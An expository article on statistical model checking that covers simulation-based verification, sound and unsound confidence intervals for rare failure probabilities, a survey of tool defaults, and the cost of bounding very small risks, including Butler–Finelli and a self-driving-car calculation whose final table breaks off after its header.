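# Statistical model checking: what simulation can prove about rare failures of a probabilistic model

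## Checking a probabilistic model by simulating it

Statistical model checking is a method for finding out how likely a system is to break a stated requirement. An analyst describes the system as a probabilistic model, and a computer executes the model many times with random choices. A program checks each execution against the requirement, and the analyst uses the counts to make a statistical claim about the probability, with a known chance of being false. Engineers simulated their designs long before the method had a name. *A survey of statistical model checking* (Agha and Palmskog, 2018) reports that they had not traditionally used simulation to reason about formal specifications, which are requirements written in a logic precise enough for a program to check. Researchers have since applied the method to hardware, biology, railway signalling and cybersecurity. The literature abbreviates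 it to SMC, which also stands for sequential Monte Carlo, a family of sampling algorithms.

Any such claim is about the model. If the model omits a way the real system can fail, no amount of simulation will reveal that failure.

### Models and runs

A probabilistic model specifies what can happen next and how likely each possibility is. The simplest kind is the discrete-time Markov chain, which consists of a set of states, a starting state and, for each state, a probability distribution over the states that may follow. These probabilities depend only on the current state, not on how the chain reached it.

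One example is a random walk on the whole numbers from 0 to 20. It starts at 1, moves up by one with probability 1/3 and down by one with probability 2/3, and stops when it reaches 0 or 20. The position might be the number of broken machines in a plant where the next event is twice as likely to be a repair as a breakdown, with 0 meaning that every machine works again and 20 that the plant is lost. The walk is small enough to solve exactly, which makes it a fair test for methods meant for models that can't be solved exactly.

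A run is one random execution of the model, long enough to decide whether the requirement holds. To draw a run of the walk, the computer picks a number uniformly between 0 and 1, moves up if the number is below 1/3 and down otherwise, and repeats until the walk stops. The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the run 1, 2, 1, 0 has probability 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/27. A run ends after a single step with probability 2/3.

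Markov chains with fixed steps don't naturally represent delays of varying length. The usual continuous-time version allows only exponentially distributed delays, in which the remaining wait doesn't depend on how long the wait has already lasted. This doesn't suit real components, which age. *Effective Stochastic Automata Model Checking by Interval Abstraction (extended version)* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and Petri, 2026) instead uses stochastic automata, whose timers can follow almost any continuous distribution. When the automaton resets a timer, the timer gets a random value from its distribution and counts down. Each edge between two locations lists the timers that must run out before the automaton can take it. For example, one timer might hold the time until a pump fails and another the time until the next inspection. The simulator draws both values, advances the clock by the smaller one,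 follows the corresponding edge, and keeps the time remaining on the other timer.

A probabilistic program is ordinary code with some random draws in it, and executing it once produces a run. The modelling languages of tools such as PRISM and Modest work much like this. A short text describes the components and their random choices, and the simulator generates states from the text as needed.

### Requirements and monitors

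Analysts write requirements in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to "and", "or" and "not". In the bounded form, each temporal operator has a time limit. F≤t φ means that φ holds at some moment within t steps, G≤t φ means that φ holds at every moment up to t, and φ U≤t ψ means that ψ becomes true within t steps and φ holds until then. The requirement "no collision within 100 steps" is written G≤100 ¬collision, where ¬ means "not".

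A monitor is the program that evaluates such a formula on a run. For the collision requirement, it checks the states in order. It stops and reports "violated" if it finds a collision, and reports "satisfied" if it passes step 100 without one. Operators can nest. For example, G≤100 (request → F≤10 reply) means that every request in the first 100 steps gets a reply within 10 steps, so the monitor must also track the oldest unanswered request and may need 110 steps to reach a verdict.

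The time limit guarantees that the monitor finishes. PRISM's manual page *Statistical Model Checking* gives the example "the state *end* occurs within 10 steps", which a run of 10 steps always settles. Without the limit, a run may go on forever without settling the property, and by default PRISM stops with an error if the property is still undecided after 10,000 steps. Some properties need no time limit. For example, the walk's requirement not to reach 20 before 0 can be checked without one because the walk eventually stops with probability 1.

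The monitor reduces each run to a single value, 1 if the run violates the requirement and 0 if it satisfies it. The runs are independent, and each gives a 1 with the same unknown probability p, the failure probability. Statistically, this is the same as tossing a biased coin, whether the model has twenty states or infinitely many.

### Testing a threshold and estimating a probability

An engineer who must meet a safety standard wants to know whether p is below a threshold, while someone comparing two designs usually wants the value of p itself. The field began with the threshold question. A precursor in 1991 used hypothesis testing to check properties in a probabilistic logic (Larsen and Legay, *Statistical Model Checking the 2018 Edition!*, 2018). *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling* (Younes and Simmons, 2002) founded statistical model checking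 under its present name. It gave a procedure for deciding whether a time-bounded property holds with at least a given probability θ.

The user sets two error limits: α, the maximum chance of rejecting a true claim, and β, the maximum chance of accepting a false one. No finite number of runs can reliably separate a probability just above θ from one just below it, so the user also chooses an indifference region, a band around θ inside which either answer is acceptable. If the true probability lies outside the band, the chance of error stays within the relevant limit, α or β. The procedure uses a sequential test, which draws runs until the evidence suffices, so the number of runs isn't known in advance. It works with any model that can generate sample executions, including models of systems for which no exact method existed.

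Younes and Simmons measured how many runs the test needs, repeating it 5,000 times at each of 201 values of the true probability. The number was typically low and rose as the true value approached θ. But their thresholds were 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, with bands extending 0.005 to 0.02 to either side. A standard of one failure in a million needs a band that fits between zero and one millionth, and these experiments don't show how many runs that would take. The logic also allows a requirement to contain a second probability threshold. The monitor then needs further simulations to judge each run, and its verdict may be wrong. If the outer test needs 1,000 runs and each inner test another 1,000, the total is a million.

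Hérault, Lassaigne and colleagues (2004), in *Approximate Probabilistic Model Checking*, estimated the probability instead. Their algorithm draws N runs of fixed length from a Markov chain and returns the fraction on which the property is true. They guaranteed that this fraction lies within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. The algorithm computes N from ε and δ before the first run, which they presented as their advantage over Younes and Simmons, who could not predict how many runs they would need.

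They also showed how a result about short runs can extend to long ones. Some properties, such as "the message eventually arrives", stay true however a run continues once they are true of its beginning. If such a property holds with probability at least b within k steps, it holds with probability at least b overall. "A collision eventually happens" is also such a property, so simulating 100 steps gives a lower bound on the probability of ever colliding, but a safety case needs an upper bound.

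In a simulation estimate, ε limits the size of the error and δ limits the chance that the error exceeds ε, so the confidence level is 1 − δ. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)*, use the phrase "probably approximately correct", in which "approximately" refers to ε and "probably" to the confidence level. If the procedure is repeated many times at a confidence level of 95%, up to one interval in twenty may miss the true value, and nothing in the output shows which ones do. In the method of Hérault and colleagues, the number of runs grows with 1/ε² but only with the logarithm of 1/δ, so raising the confidence level takes far fewer extra runs than reducing the error. They accordingly set δ to one in ten billion and left ε at 0.01.

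The error can be absolute or relative. An absolute error of ε means the estimate lies between p − ε and p + ε. A relative error of ε means it lies between p − εp and p + εp, so the permitted deviation shrinks with the probability. The choice hardly matters for a coin that lands heads about half the time.

An estimate can also settle a threshold question if the threshold falls outside the interval around the estimate. PRISM offers three estimation methods and one sequential test, which gives only a yes-or-no result.

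### Computing the probability from all the states

The older, exhaustive form of probabilistic model checking computes probabilities without sampling. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) traces it to the 1980s, when researchers who wanted to prove randomised algorithms correct devised ways to compute the probability that a probabilistic program satisfies a temporal formula. In a Markov chain, the probability of eventual failure from any state is the average of the probabilities of failure from its successors, weighted by how likely each successor is. This gives one linear equation per state, and a computer solves the system.

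The obstacle is the number of equations. States multiply as components combine, so ten components with ten states each can give ten billion states. Compact encodings help a great deal when a model is regular, and Kwiatkowska and colleagues cite an analysis of the Bluetooth protocol that handled models of more than 10¹⁰ states. Hérault and colleagues looked for the size at which exhaustive checking fails, using the dining philosophers, a standard puzzle in which n philosophers around a table share n forks and each needs two forks to eat. They ran PRISM's exhaustive method and their own simulator, APMC, on a workstation with 512 MB of memory to check that whenever a philosopher is hungry, some philosopher eventually eats.

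| Philosophers | States | Exhaustive (PRISM), seconds | Simulation (APMC), seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64,858 | 0.87 | 56 |
| 10 | 4.21 × 10⁹ | 12 | 125 |
| 20 | 1.77 × 10¹⁹ | 137 | 387 |
| 25 | 1.14 × 10²⁴ | 2,470 | 531 |
| 30 | not built | out of memory | 823 |
| 100 | not built | out of memory | 8,364 |

With up to 20 philosophers, the exhaustive method was faster and gave a better answer. The requirement was that somebody eats with probability 1, and a simulation accurate to within 0.01 cannot distinguish 1 from 0.995. With 30 or more philosophers, only the simulator returned a result. It keeps one run in memory at a time, whatever the size of the model.

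The same trade-off still decides which method people use. *Probabilistic Verification for Modular Network-on-Chip Systems*, a 2025 study of on-chip networks, relies mainly on simulation for its scalability, although the toolset it uses includes an exhaustive checker. It warns that models with rare events may take hundreds of thousands of runs. Stochastic automata are even harder to check exhaustively, because their timers take real values, which makes the number of states infinite. Until recently, simulation was the only effective option for them. D'Argenio and colleagues now replace each continuous draw with a choice among finitely many intervals, which yields a finite model and guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the probability. Their prototype can handle automata of reasonable size.

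Simulation scales better than exhaustive computation but gives up certainty. The result of a properly done exhaustive computation doesn't depend on chance. But the method itself can be flawed. Budde and colleagues recall that the usual stopping rule of value iteration, a standard algorithm in exhaustive checkers, allowed arbitrarily wrong results until researchers repaired it. That defect could be fixed, whereas the δ in a statistical guarantee shrinks with more runs but never reaches zero.

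### The walk example solved

The walk has only 19 states in which the outcome is undecided, so the exhaustive method can be done by hand. Lecture notes on probability treat it as the gambler's ruin problem, in which a gambler stakes one coin at a time until he is broke or reaches his target. The derivation below follows *First Step Analysis* (Ma, 2026). *Gambler's Ruin Problem* (Sigman, 2009) gives the same one.

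Let h(i) be the probability of reaching 20 before 0 from position i. At the ends, h(0) = 0 and h(20) = 1. Everywhere else the first step leads up with probability 1/3 and down with probability 2/3, so

h(i) = 1/3 · h(i+1) + 2/3 · h(i−1).

Multiplying by 3 and rearranging gives

h(i+1) − h(i) = 2 · [h(i) − h(i−1)].

Each gap between neighbouring values is thus twice the one below it. The first gap is h(1) − h(0) = h(1), so the twenty gaps are h(1), 2h(1), 4h(1) and so on up to 2¹⁹h(1). Together they span the distance from h(0) = 0 to h(20) = 1, and their sum is (2²⁰ − 1) · h(1). Hence

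p = h(1) = 1/(2²⁰ − 1) = 1/1,048,575 ≈ 9.54 × 10⁻⁷,

or about 9.5 failures in ten million runs. From position i the same argument gives (2ⁱ − 1)/(2²⁰ − 1), which is roughly one in a thousand at position 10 and almost exactly one half at 19. The shortest way to fail, nineteen steps up in a row, has probability (1/3)¹⁹ and accounts for less than a thousandth of p. Nearly all failures climb with setbacks on the way.

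Ma also derives the expected length of a run, which is just under three steps for this walk. Each run therefore takes almost no computation, and the total depends on how many runs are needed to learn something about p.

With the settings that Hérault and colleagues used for the philosophers, ε = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, their method would draw about 949,000 runs of the walk. On average 0.9 of those runs would fail, and there is a 40% chance that none would. The estimate would be zero or very close to it, which meets the guarantee because it is well within 0.01 of p. But 0.01 is about ten thousand times larger than p, and an estimate of zero would also meet the guarantee for a walk that fails once in two hundred runs.

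## Confidence intervals from a fixed number of runs

Suppose an analyst simulates a fixed number of runs, n, and sees k failures. The obvious estimate of the failure probability is p̂ = k/n. A confidence interval adds a lower and an upper limit, and a safety argument usually needs the upper one. Several methods compute the interval from n and k alone. Their intervals differ in width, and those from some of the most popular methods miss the true probability more often than the stated confidence level allows.

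### Coverage and soundness

The count k, and therefore the interval, varies from one set of runs to the next. A method's coverage is the probability that its interval contains the true p. When each run either fails or succeeds, a computer can calculate the coverage exactly. With n runs there are n + 1 possible counts, and the binomial distribution gives the probability of each. The computer finds the interval for every count, then adds up the probabilities of the counts whose intervals contain p.

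A method is sound if its coverage is at least 1 − δ for every p and every number of runs it permits. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) point out in *What Are the Odds?* that some textbook intervals reach 1 − δ only on average over all values of p between 0 and 1. High coverage in the middle of the range can make up for low coverage at the ends, so the coverage of these intervals can be below 1 − δ for a safe system, where p is close to 0.

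Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because the interval from 0 to 1 always contains p. A useful method must also give narrow intervals.

### The Chernoff–Hoeffding bound

Okamoto proved the simplest sound bound for yes-or-no outcomes in 1959, and Hoeffding extended it to other bounded quantities in 1963. The proof uses a technique associated with Chernoff, so the bound is named after all three.

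Let X₁, …, Xₙ be the verdicts on the runs, with 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The aim is to limit the probability that p̂ exceeds p by ε or more. The proof starts from Markov's inequality: a quantity Y that is never negative reaches a or more with probability at most E[Y]/a, where E[Y] is its mean. Applied directly to the count of failures, this gives a weak result. The proof therefore applies it to an exponential, which grows very fast when the deviation is large. For any s > 0,

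P(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−snε) · E[exp(s · Σ(Xᵢ − p))].

The runs are independent, so the mean on the right is a product of n equal factors. Each factor is

M(s) = (1 − p) · exp(−sp) + p · exp(s(1 − p)).

The next step is to show that M(s) ≤ exp(s²/8). At s = 0, the logarithm of M(s) is zero and so is its slope. Its second derivative has the form q(1 − q) for some q between 0 and 1, and such a product never exceeds 1/4. A function that starts flat at zero and has a second derivative of at most 1/4 stays at or below s²/8. Hence

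P(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−snε + ns²/8).

This holds for every positive s, and s = 4ε makes the right-hand side smallest, namely exp(−2nε²). The same argument limits the probability that p̂ falls short of p by ε or more. The two probabilities together are at most 2 · exp(−2nε²). Setting this to at most δ and solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For 95% confidence and ε = 0.01, the logarithm is about 3.689, so 18,445 runs are needed. Hérault and colleagues used a version with a larger constant, which requires about 949,000 runs for their settings. The formula here requires about 119,000.

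If n is fixed instead, the interval is p̂ ± √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). Its width doesn't depend on how many runs failed (apart from trimming at 0 and 1). But the number of failures varies much less when p is near 0 than when it is near 1/2. The interval doesn't reflect this difference because its proof replaces q(1 − q) by 1/4.

### The Clopper–Pearson interval

Clopper and Pearson published a better method in 1934. It uses the binomial distribution directly to find the values of p that are compatible with the observed count. The upper limit is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have probability δ/2. The lower limit is the value at which k or more failures would have probability δ/2. If k = 0, the lower limit is 0, and if k = n, the upper limit is 1.

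The interval contains the true p with probability at least 1 − δ, for every n and without approximation. Its upper limit lies below p only if the observed count is so low that, under p, a count that low or lower has probability less than δ/2. Such counts run from zero up to some largest value, so the probability of getting any of them is less than δ/2. By the same reasoning, the lower limit lies above p with probability less than δ/2, so the interval misses p with probability less than δ. Coverage usually exceeds 1 − δ because counts are whole numbers and the tail probability is rarely exactly δ/2.

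If 50 runs produce no failures, the upper limit u on the failure probability at 95% confidence solves (1 − u)⁵⁰ = 0.025, which gives u ≈ 0.071. The Chernoff–Hoeffding limit for the same data is 0.192. Both are correct, but the second is almost three times as high.

Meggendorfer and colleagues proved that, for a given number of runs, the interval is widest when half of them fail. An analyst can therefore plan the number of runs in advance by using a computer to find the smallest n at which this widest interval has a half-width of at most ε. For 95% confidence and ε = 0.01, Budde and colleagues give 9,701 runs, little more than half the 18,445 that Okamoto's bound requires. This method needs fewer runs because it uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a general inequality.

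The Clopper–Pearson interval has a much larger advantage when failures are rare. If none of the 9,701 runs fails, its upper limit is about 0.00038, while the Chernoff–Hoeffding limit is 0.014. The walk would almost certainly produce no failures in that many runs, and even the Clopper–Pearson limit is about 400 times the walk's true failure probability.

Methods by Blyth, Still and Casella and by Wang are also sound and give slightly shorter intervals, but they are hard to implement and slow to compute. Budde and colleagues recommend Clopper–Pearson and see no use for the Okamoto bound in estimating probabilities. In their calculation for 50 runs at 90% confidence, the Okamoto bound's coverage was above 98% throughout, and this excess coverage requires extra runs.

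### Why the normal interval fails near 0 and 1

Most statistics textbooks teach another interval first. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent results has approximately a normal distribution. At 95% confidence this leads to

p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

The square root estimates how much p̂ would vary between repetitions of the experiment. In the example with 50 runs and no failures, p̂ and the square root are both 0, so the interval has zero width. Taken literally, this interval means we can be 95% confident that the system cannot fail. But if the true failure probability is 1%, 50 runs contain no failure with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. The nominal 95% interval therefore contains the true probability only about 39% of the time.

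A large number of runs does not guarantee that the approximation works. With 100,000 runs of the walk, the expected number of failures is 0.095. About 91% of such samples contain no failures, which gives an interval of zero width that misses p, so the interval covers p only about 9% of the time. With a few failures, the interval has some width, but its lower limit can be negative. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) gives the condition under which this happens, which for 50 runs means one to three failures. The paper is about tests of language models, where each question corresponds to a run. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals covered the true value 92.5% of the time.

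The Wilson interval avoids the zero width because it calculates the variation from each candidate p instead of from p̂. It still relies on the normal approximation, so its coverage can fall below the stated confidence level. *SENTIL* (2026), which describes a tool for checking probabilistic requirements while a system operates, tested both Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals with 100 samples per interval and 10,000 repetitions of each set-up. Coverage was one to two percentage points below the confidence level for the Wilson intervals and above it for the Clopper–Pearson intervals.

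A continuity correction widens the Wilson interval to account for counts being whole numbers. Meggendorfer and colleagues at first listed the corrected version among the sound methods, but all three later worked with Budde and colleagues, who classify it as unsound because its coverage is too low at high confidence levels when p is near 0 or 1. The shortfall is small, but it occurs in the cases that matter for rare failures.

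### What the tools do by default

Budde and colleagues surveyed eleven statistical model checkers and recorded the default method of each. They relied on the papers describing the tools and, for five of them, also on current versions or documentation. The table gives the defaults for probabilities. In the right-hand column, "repeated" means that the tool recomputes the interval after every run and stops once it is narrow enough. This makes even Clopper–Pearson unsound, because the results then influence when sampling ends.

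| Tool | Fixed number of runs | Fixed width |
|---|---|---|
| C-SMC | Okamoto (sound) | – |
| COSMOS | Clopper–Pearson (sound) | repeated normal |
| FIG | Wilson | repeated Student's t |
| HYPEG | – | repeated Student's t |
| modes, earlier version | Okamoto (sound) | Chen |
| MultiVeSta | – | repeated normal |
| Plasma Lab | Okamoto (sound) | Okamoto (sound) |
| PRISM | Student's t | repeated Student's t |
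| SBIP | normal | Okamoto (sound) |
| SMC Storm | – | Chen |
| UPPAAL SMC | Clopper–Pearson (sound) | repeated Clopper–Pearson |

Of the eight tools that let the user fix the number of runs, five use a sound method, and three of those five use the wasteful Okamoto bound. Only two of the ten tools that let the user fix the interval's width use a sound method, and both use Okamoto. Student's t replaces the factor 1.96 with a slightly larger one, but the interval still has zero width when the estimated variation is zero. Chen's method had adequate coverage in every case Budde and colleagues tested, but nobody has fully proved it sound.

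A tool can use an unsound method by default on purpose, as UPPAAL does. Its documentation page *Confidence Intervals* explains that its repeated Clopper–Pearson procedure needs at most 411 runs for ε = 0.05 at 95% confidence, and as few as 72 when the probability is very small, while Chernoff–Hoeffding needs 738. Part of this reduction is legitimate because Clopper–Pearson is the better method, but the rest comes from stopping early, so the confidence level is no longer guaranteed.

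The audit led to changes in modes, the simulator of the Modest toolset, on which some of the auditors work. For probabilities, modes now uses Clopper–Pearson in both settings. When the user asks for a fixed width, it calculates the number of runs in advance from the worst case, so the results can't influence when it stops. An intermediate version still used the corrected Wilson interval as its default, which version 3.1.281 replaced. Users can still select other methods on the command line, but by default modes now chooses sound methods over unsound ones and, among the sound ones, those that need fewer runs.

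### Expected cost and harm

To answer some questions, an analyst needs a number from each run instead of a verdict. For example, an accident may kill one person or a thousand, and the analyst may want to know the average harm per run. The literature is mostly about expected rewards, but the same mathematics applies to harm.

Budde and colleagues show how badly the normal interval can perform when outcomes are rare, using a model that takes a single random step. A run earns a reward of 1,000 with probability 1/1,000 and nothing otherwise, so the mean is 1. They repeatedly drew samples of 500 runs and computed a nominal 95% interval from each. These intervals covered the mean only about 39% of the time. About 61% of such samples never contain the rare outcome, so their average and estimated variation are both zero, which produces the same zero-width interval as above.

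In this model a better method can solve the problem, provided the analyst knows that no outcome exceeds 1,000. Without an upper limit on the outcomes, no sound method can guarantee a finite upper limit on the mean. Suppose a method reports a mean of at most 10 after a million runs that all have outcome 0. In a model where one run in a billion has outcome 20 billion and the rest have outcome 0, the mean is 20, but a million runs will miss the large outcome with probability 99.9%, and the method will again report 10. For any number of runs and any reported limit, some model has an outcome rare enough to be missed and large enough to make the limit wrong.

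The limit must therefore come from knowledge of the model. If a requirement covers c steps and no state costs more than r, a run costs at most (c + 1) · r, counting the starting state. For outcomes between a and b, Hoeffding's inequality gives the interval

average ± (b − a) · √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

The width is proportional to the range of possible outcomes, even if the extreme ones are rare. For 500 runs and costs between 0 and 1,000, the half-width is about 61. If every sampled run costs 0, the upper limit on the mean is about 61, although the true mean is 1. An analyst who also knows that 0 and 1,000 are the only possible costs can apply Clopper–Pearson to the rare event and obtain an upper limit of about 7.4.

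The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, or DKW, makes better use of the data. Let F(x) be the true probability that a run costs x or less, and F̂(x) the fraction of sampled runs that do. The inequality limits the largest gap between the two curves over all x at once:

P(largest gap > Δ) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nΔ²).

Setting the right-hand side to δ gives Δ = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). With probability at least 1 − δ, the whole true curve lies in a band extending Δ above and below the observed one. The mean is lowest if the true curve follows the upper edge of the band and highest if it follows the lower edge. To compute the lower limit on the mean, the analyst replaces the largest sampled costs, a fraction Δ of the sample, with a and then averages. For the upper limit, the analyst instead replaces the smallest costs, again a fraction Δ of the sample, with b.

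If costs range from 0 to 100 and each of 1,000 runs costs exactly 10, then Δ is 0.043 at 95% confidence. Hoeffding's interval is 5.7 to 14.3, and the DKW interval is 9.6 to 13.9, half as wide. Budde and colleagues prove that the DKW interval always lies inside Hoeffding's and is never less than half as wide. Over 44 benchmark problems with 500,000 runs each, Hoeffding's intervals were on average 1.72 times as wide as the DKW intervals. The DKW intervals were narrower mostly because their lower limits were higher. Their upper limits were about as high as Hoeffding's, because both methods give the maximum cost b the same weight.

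The same 44 problems use models that nobody designed to make these methods fail. For each problem, Budde and colleagues computed 5,000 intervals at a confidence level of 95%, each from 1,000 runs. The normal interval's coverage was clearly below 95% on 10 problems, and 90.8% at its lowest. Its average coverage was 94.6%, so the typical shortfall on ordinary models is slight, and the severe failures come from outcomes that a sample is likely to miss. The Hoeffding and DKW intervals never fell short, but their coverage was practically 100%, which means they were much wider than the confidence level required.

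### Lower bounds when costs have no limit

Even a small model can have costs with no upper limit. If a run tosses a fair coin until the first head and each toss adds 1 to the cost, the mean cost is 2, but the total can be any positive whole number. Any loop that adds cost makes the total unbounded.

In a finite Markov chain, very long runs are very unlikely. Budde and colleagues use this to prove that sound two-sided intervals for the total cost are possible in principle, given the number of states, the smallest transition probability and the highest cost per state. They find a length such that longer runs contribute almost nothing to the mean. For a chain with five states, a smallest probability of 0.05 and a permitted error of 1, that length is more than 500 million steps. The resulting limit on the cost is far too high to be useful in practice.

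The analyst can still compute a lower limit on the mean, because costs can't be negative. To do so, the analyst sets the largest fraction Δ of the sampled costs to zero and averages the result. By the DKW inequality, this is a sound lower limit for any sample size, and it approaches the true mean as the sample grows. On the benchmarks, ten times as many runs reduced the gap between the limit and the true mean by a factor of 2.6 on average. The size of the gap depends on the tail of the cost distribution. In one model of a wireless network, with a true mean cost of 35,914, the lower limit was 10,812 after 100 runs, 26,583 after 10,000 and 34,519 after a million.

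A lower limit is less useful than an upper limit for harm, because it can show that a design does too much damage on average but can't show that the damage is acceptable.

### Quantiles and the tail of a harm distribution

Systems with very different risks can also have the same average. A mean harm of 1 may come from a system that does a little damage in every run or from one that causes a disaster once in a thousand runs. In *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025) extended sound estimation to measures that describe other features of the distribution, and added two of them, the quantile and conditional value at risk, to the tool modes. The t-quantile is the smallest value v such that a run's outcome is at most v with probability at least t. Conditional value at risk is the average over a fixed share of outcomes at one end of the distribution.

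The DKW band gives bounds on both quantiles and means. If the true curve lies in the band, the true t-quantile lies between the points where the band's two edges reach height t. The same band works for any number of quantiles and means simultaneously, without dividing δ among them. On a benchmark with 17 billion states, 1,000 runs placed the 0.3-quantile between 10 and 11, but gave only a lower bound of 11.82 for the mean of the same quantity.

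Quantiles thus need no upper limit on outcomes, but more runs do not always narrow their confidence intervals. If the outcomes are 1 and 2 with equal probability, the 0.5-quantile is 1, but an arbitrarily small increase in the probability of 2 moves it to 2. A sound upper confidence limit on this quantile therefore cannot fall below 2, however many runs are made.

The band is least informative in the upper tail. Its lower edge never rises above 1 − Δ, so it gives a finite upper limit on the t-quantile only if t is at most 1 − Δ. For the 0.99-quantile at 95% confidence, Δ must be 0.01 or less, which again takes 18,445 runs. The 0.999-quantile takes about 1.84 million. The band needs this many runs because it must hold everywhere at once, and an analyst who wants just one quantile needs fewer. The probability that n runs all fall below the 0.999-quantile is at most 0.999ⁿ, which is less than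 5% for n = 2,995. The largest of 2,995 outcomes is therefore a valid 95% upper limit on that quantile.

Budde and colleagues define conditional value at risk for rewards, where low values are bad, as the average of the lowest outcomes. This average leaves out the upper tail, so they obtain useful confidence limits on both sides even when rewards are unlimited. When the outcome is a harm, the worst values are the highest. An average over the worst 1% of harms therefore depends on rare, enormous outcomes that a sample can miss, and it has no finite upper confidence limit without a known maximum b.

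If the maximum harm b is known, the DKW band gives an upper limit on the average harm over the worst 1% of runs, but it takes many runs for this limit to become informative. The band allows for a fraction Δ of all runs to cause the maximum harm. If Δ is 1% or more, these runs could make up the entire worst 1%, so the limit is b. After a million runs without any harm, Δ is still 0.00136, enough to fill 13.6% of the worst 1%. If b is 1,000 deaths, the upper limit is then 136 deaths.

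## What it costs to bound a very small probability

A million runs without harm put an upper bound on the probability of harm, but they are weak evidence about how bad the worst outcomes are. A short calculation gives both the bound and the number of runs needed to show that the model meets a safety target.

### Runs without a failure

If each run fails with probability p, then n independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. An analyst who has seen n clean runs can reject every value of p for which this probability is below δ. The largest value that survives is 1 − δ^(1/n). For small probabilities ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so at confidence level 1 − δ

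p ≤ ln(1/δ)/n, approximately.

If n independent runs produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure probability p is about 3/n, because ln(1/δ) is about 3 when δ = 0.05. Showing that p is at most one in a million therefore takes about 3 million runs without a failure. This is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit. The two-sided 95% interval splits δ equally between its two sides, which raises the 3 to about 3.7.

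With ε = 10⁻⁶, the Okamoto formula requires about 1.8 trillion runs, about 600,000 times as many as the zero-failure bound. The formula requires enough runs to cover the large variation at p = 1/2, whatever the true p, so the number of runs grows with 1/ε², while for the zero-failure bound it grows only with 1/ε.

The bound that needs fewer runs is available only if no run fails. The walk's failure probability is 9.54 × 10⁻⁷, which meets a standard of one in a million, but the chance of seeing no failures in 3 million runs is only about 6%. To have a 95% chance of passing this test, a system needs a failure probability of about 1.7 × 10⁻⁸, nearly sixty times lower than the standard.

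### Estimating the probability itself

To compare two designs, an analyst needs an estimate of p, not just an upper limit. The estimate k/n has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the relative standard error, which is close to 1/√(np) for small p. A relative standard error of 10% therefore requires about 100 failures, which takes about 100/p runs. For the walk, this is about 105 million runs. A computer can do these quickly because each run takes about three steps. If each run took one second, the same estimate would take more than three years on one processor. Reducing the error to 1% requires a hundred times as many runs.

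The figure 100/p is hard to use for planning, because p is the unknown. Dagum, Karp, Luby and Ross (2000), in *An Optimal Algorithm for Monte Carlo Estimation*, solved this by fixing the number of failures instead of the number of runs. For a relative error ε and a confidence level 1 − δ, their stopping rule computes

Υ₁ = 1 + (1 + ε) · 4(e − 2) · ln(2/δ)/ε².

The rule draws runs until the number of failures reaches Υ₁ and returns Υ₁/N, where N is the number of runs drawn. Sampling therefore takes longer when failures are rarer. For ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, the rule requires 1,167 failures, which for the walk takes about 1.2 billion runs on average.

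The rule also applies to outcomes anywhere between 0 and 1. *Inverse Sampling for Nonasymptotic Sequential Estimation of Bounded Variable Means* (2007) argues that the proof of its guarantee has a gap that the original argument cannot close. For rare yes-or-no failures, the guarantee can be checked by direct calculation. With 1,167 failures, the estimate is off by more than 10% in about one repetition in a thousand, far less often than the permitted 5%, so the rule is conservative here. By the normal approximation, 384 failures would be enough, which would take about 400 million runs of the walk.

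Dagum and colleagues also proved a lower bound. Any method that achieves relative error ε with confidence 1 − δ from independent results between 0 and 1 needs, on average, at least

c · ln(2/δ) · max(σ², εμ)/(ε²μ²)

runs, where μ is the mean of the results, σ² is their variance and c is a fixed constant. For rare failures both μ and σ² are close to p, so the cost is proportional to 1/(ε²p). A cleverer formula applied to the same verdicts can improve the constant but cannot remove the factor 1/p. Importance sampling and splitting avoid it by changing how the runs are drawn. Otherwise the analyst must bring in information beyond the verdicts.

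### Life-critical software and self-driving cars

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated what it would take to test real software, such as an aircraft's control program, against a requirement of at most one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. This corresponds to a mean time to failure of 10¹⁰ hours. They assumed that every input has the same probability of causing a failure, and that testers run the software under operating conditions and see only whether it fails.

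A single copy that just meets the requirement would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once reduces the average wait to 114 years, but one failure is too little evidence. Butler and Finelli designed a test that rejects an acceptable system 5% of the time and accepts one that fails ten times as often about 1% of the time. The test has to continue until the third failure, which takes an expected 342 years with 10,000 copies.

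They then considered two ways of avoiding so much testing. One was to use reliability growth models, which predict the failure rate of a repaired program from the failures that led to earlier repairs. In one experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six repairs. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

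The other idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million executions, and they fail independently, a system that executes once per second fails with probability 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without independence, the probability could be as high as 10⁻². Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Even if more reliable versions showed no joint failures in testing, ruling out joint failures at the rates that matter would take infeasibly long.

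Simulation relaxes one of these constraints. By the zero-failure bound, demonstrating the requirement at 95% confidence takes 3 billion missions without a failure. If a simulator completes a ten-hour mission in one second, 10,000 processors can run them all in three and a half days. But the result covers a software fault only if the model contains that fault.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, did a similar calculation for self-driving cars. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles driven. The table gives the test miles needed to compare a car with these benchmarks at 95% confidence.

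| What the test should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
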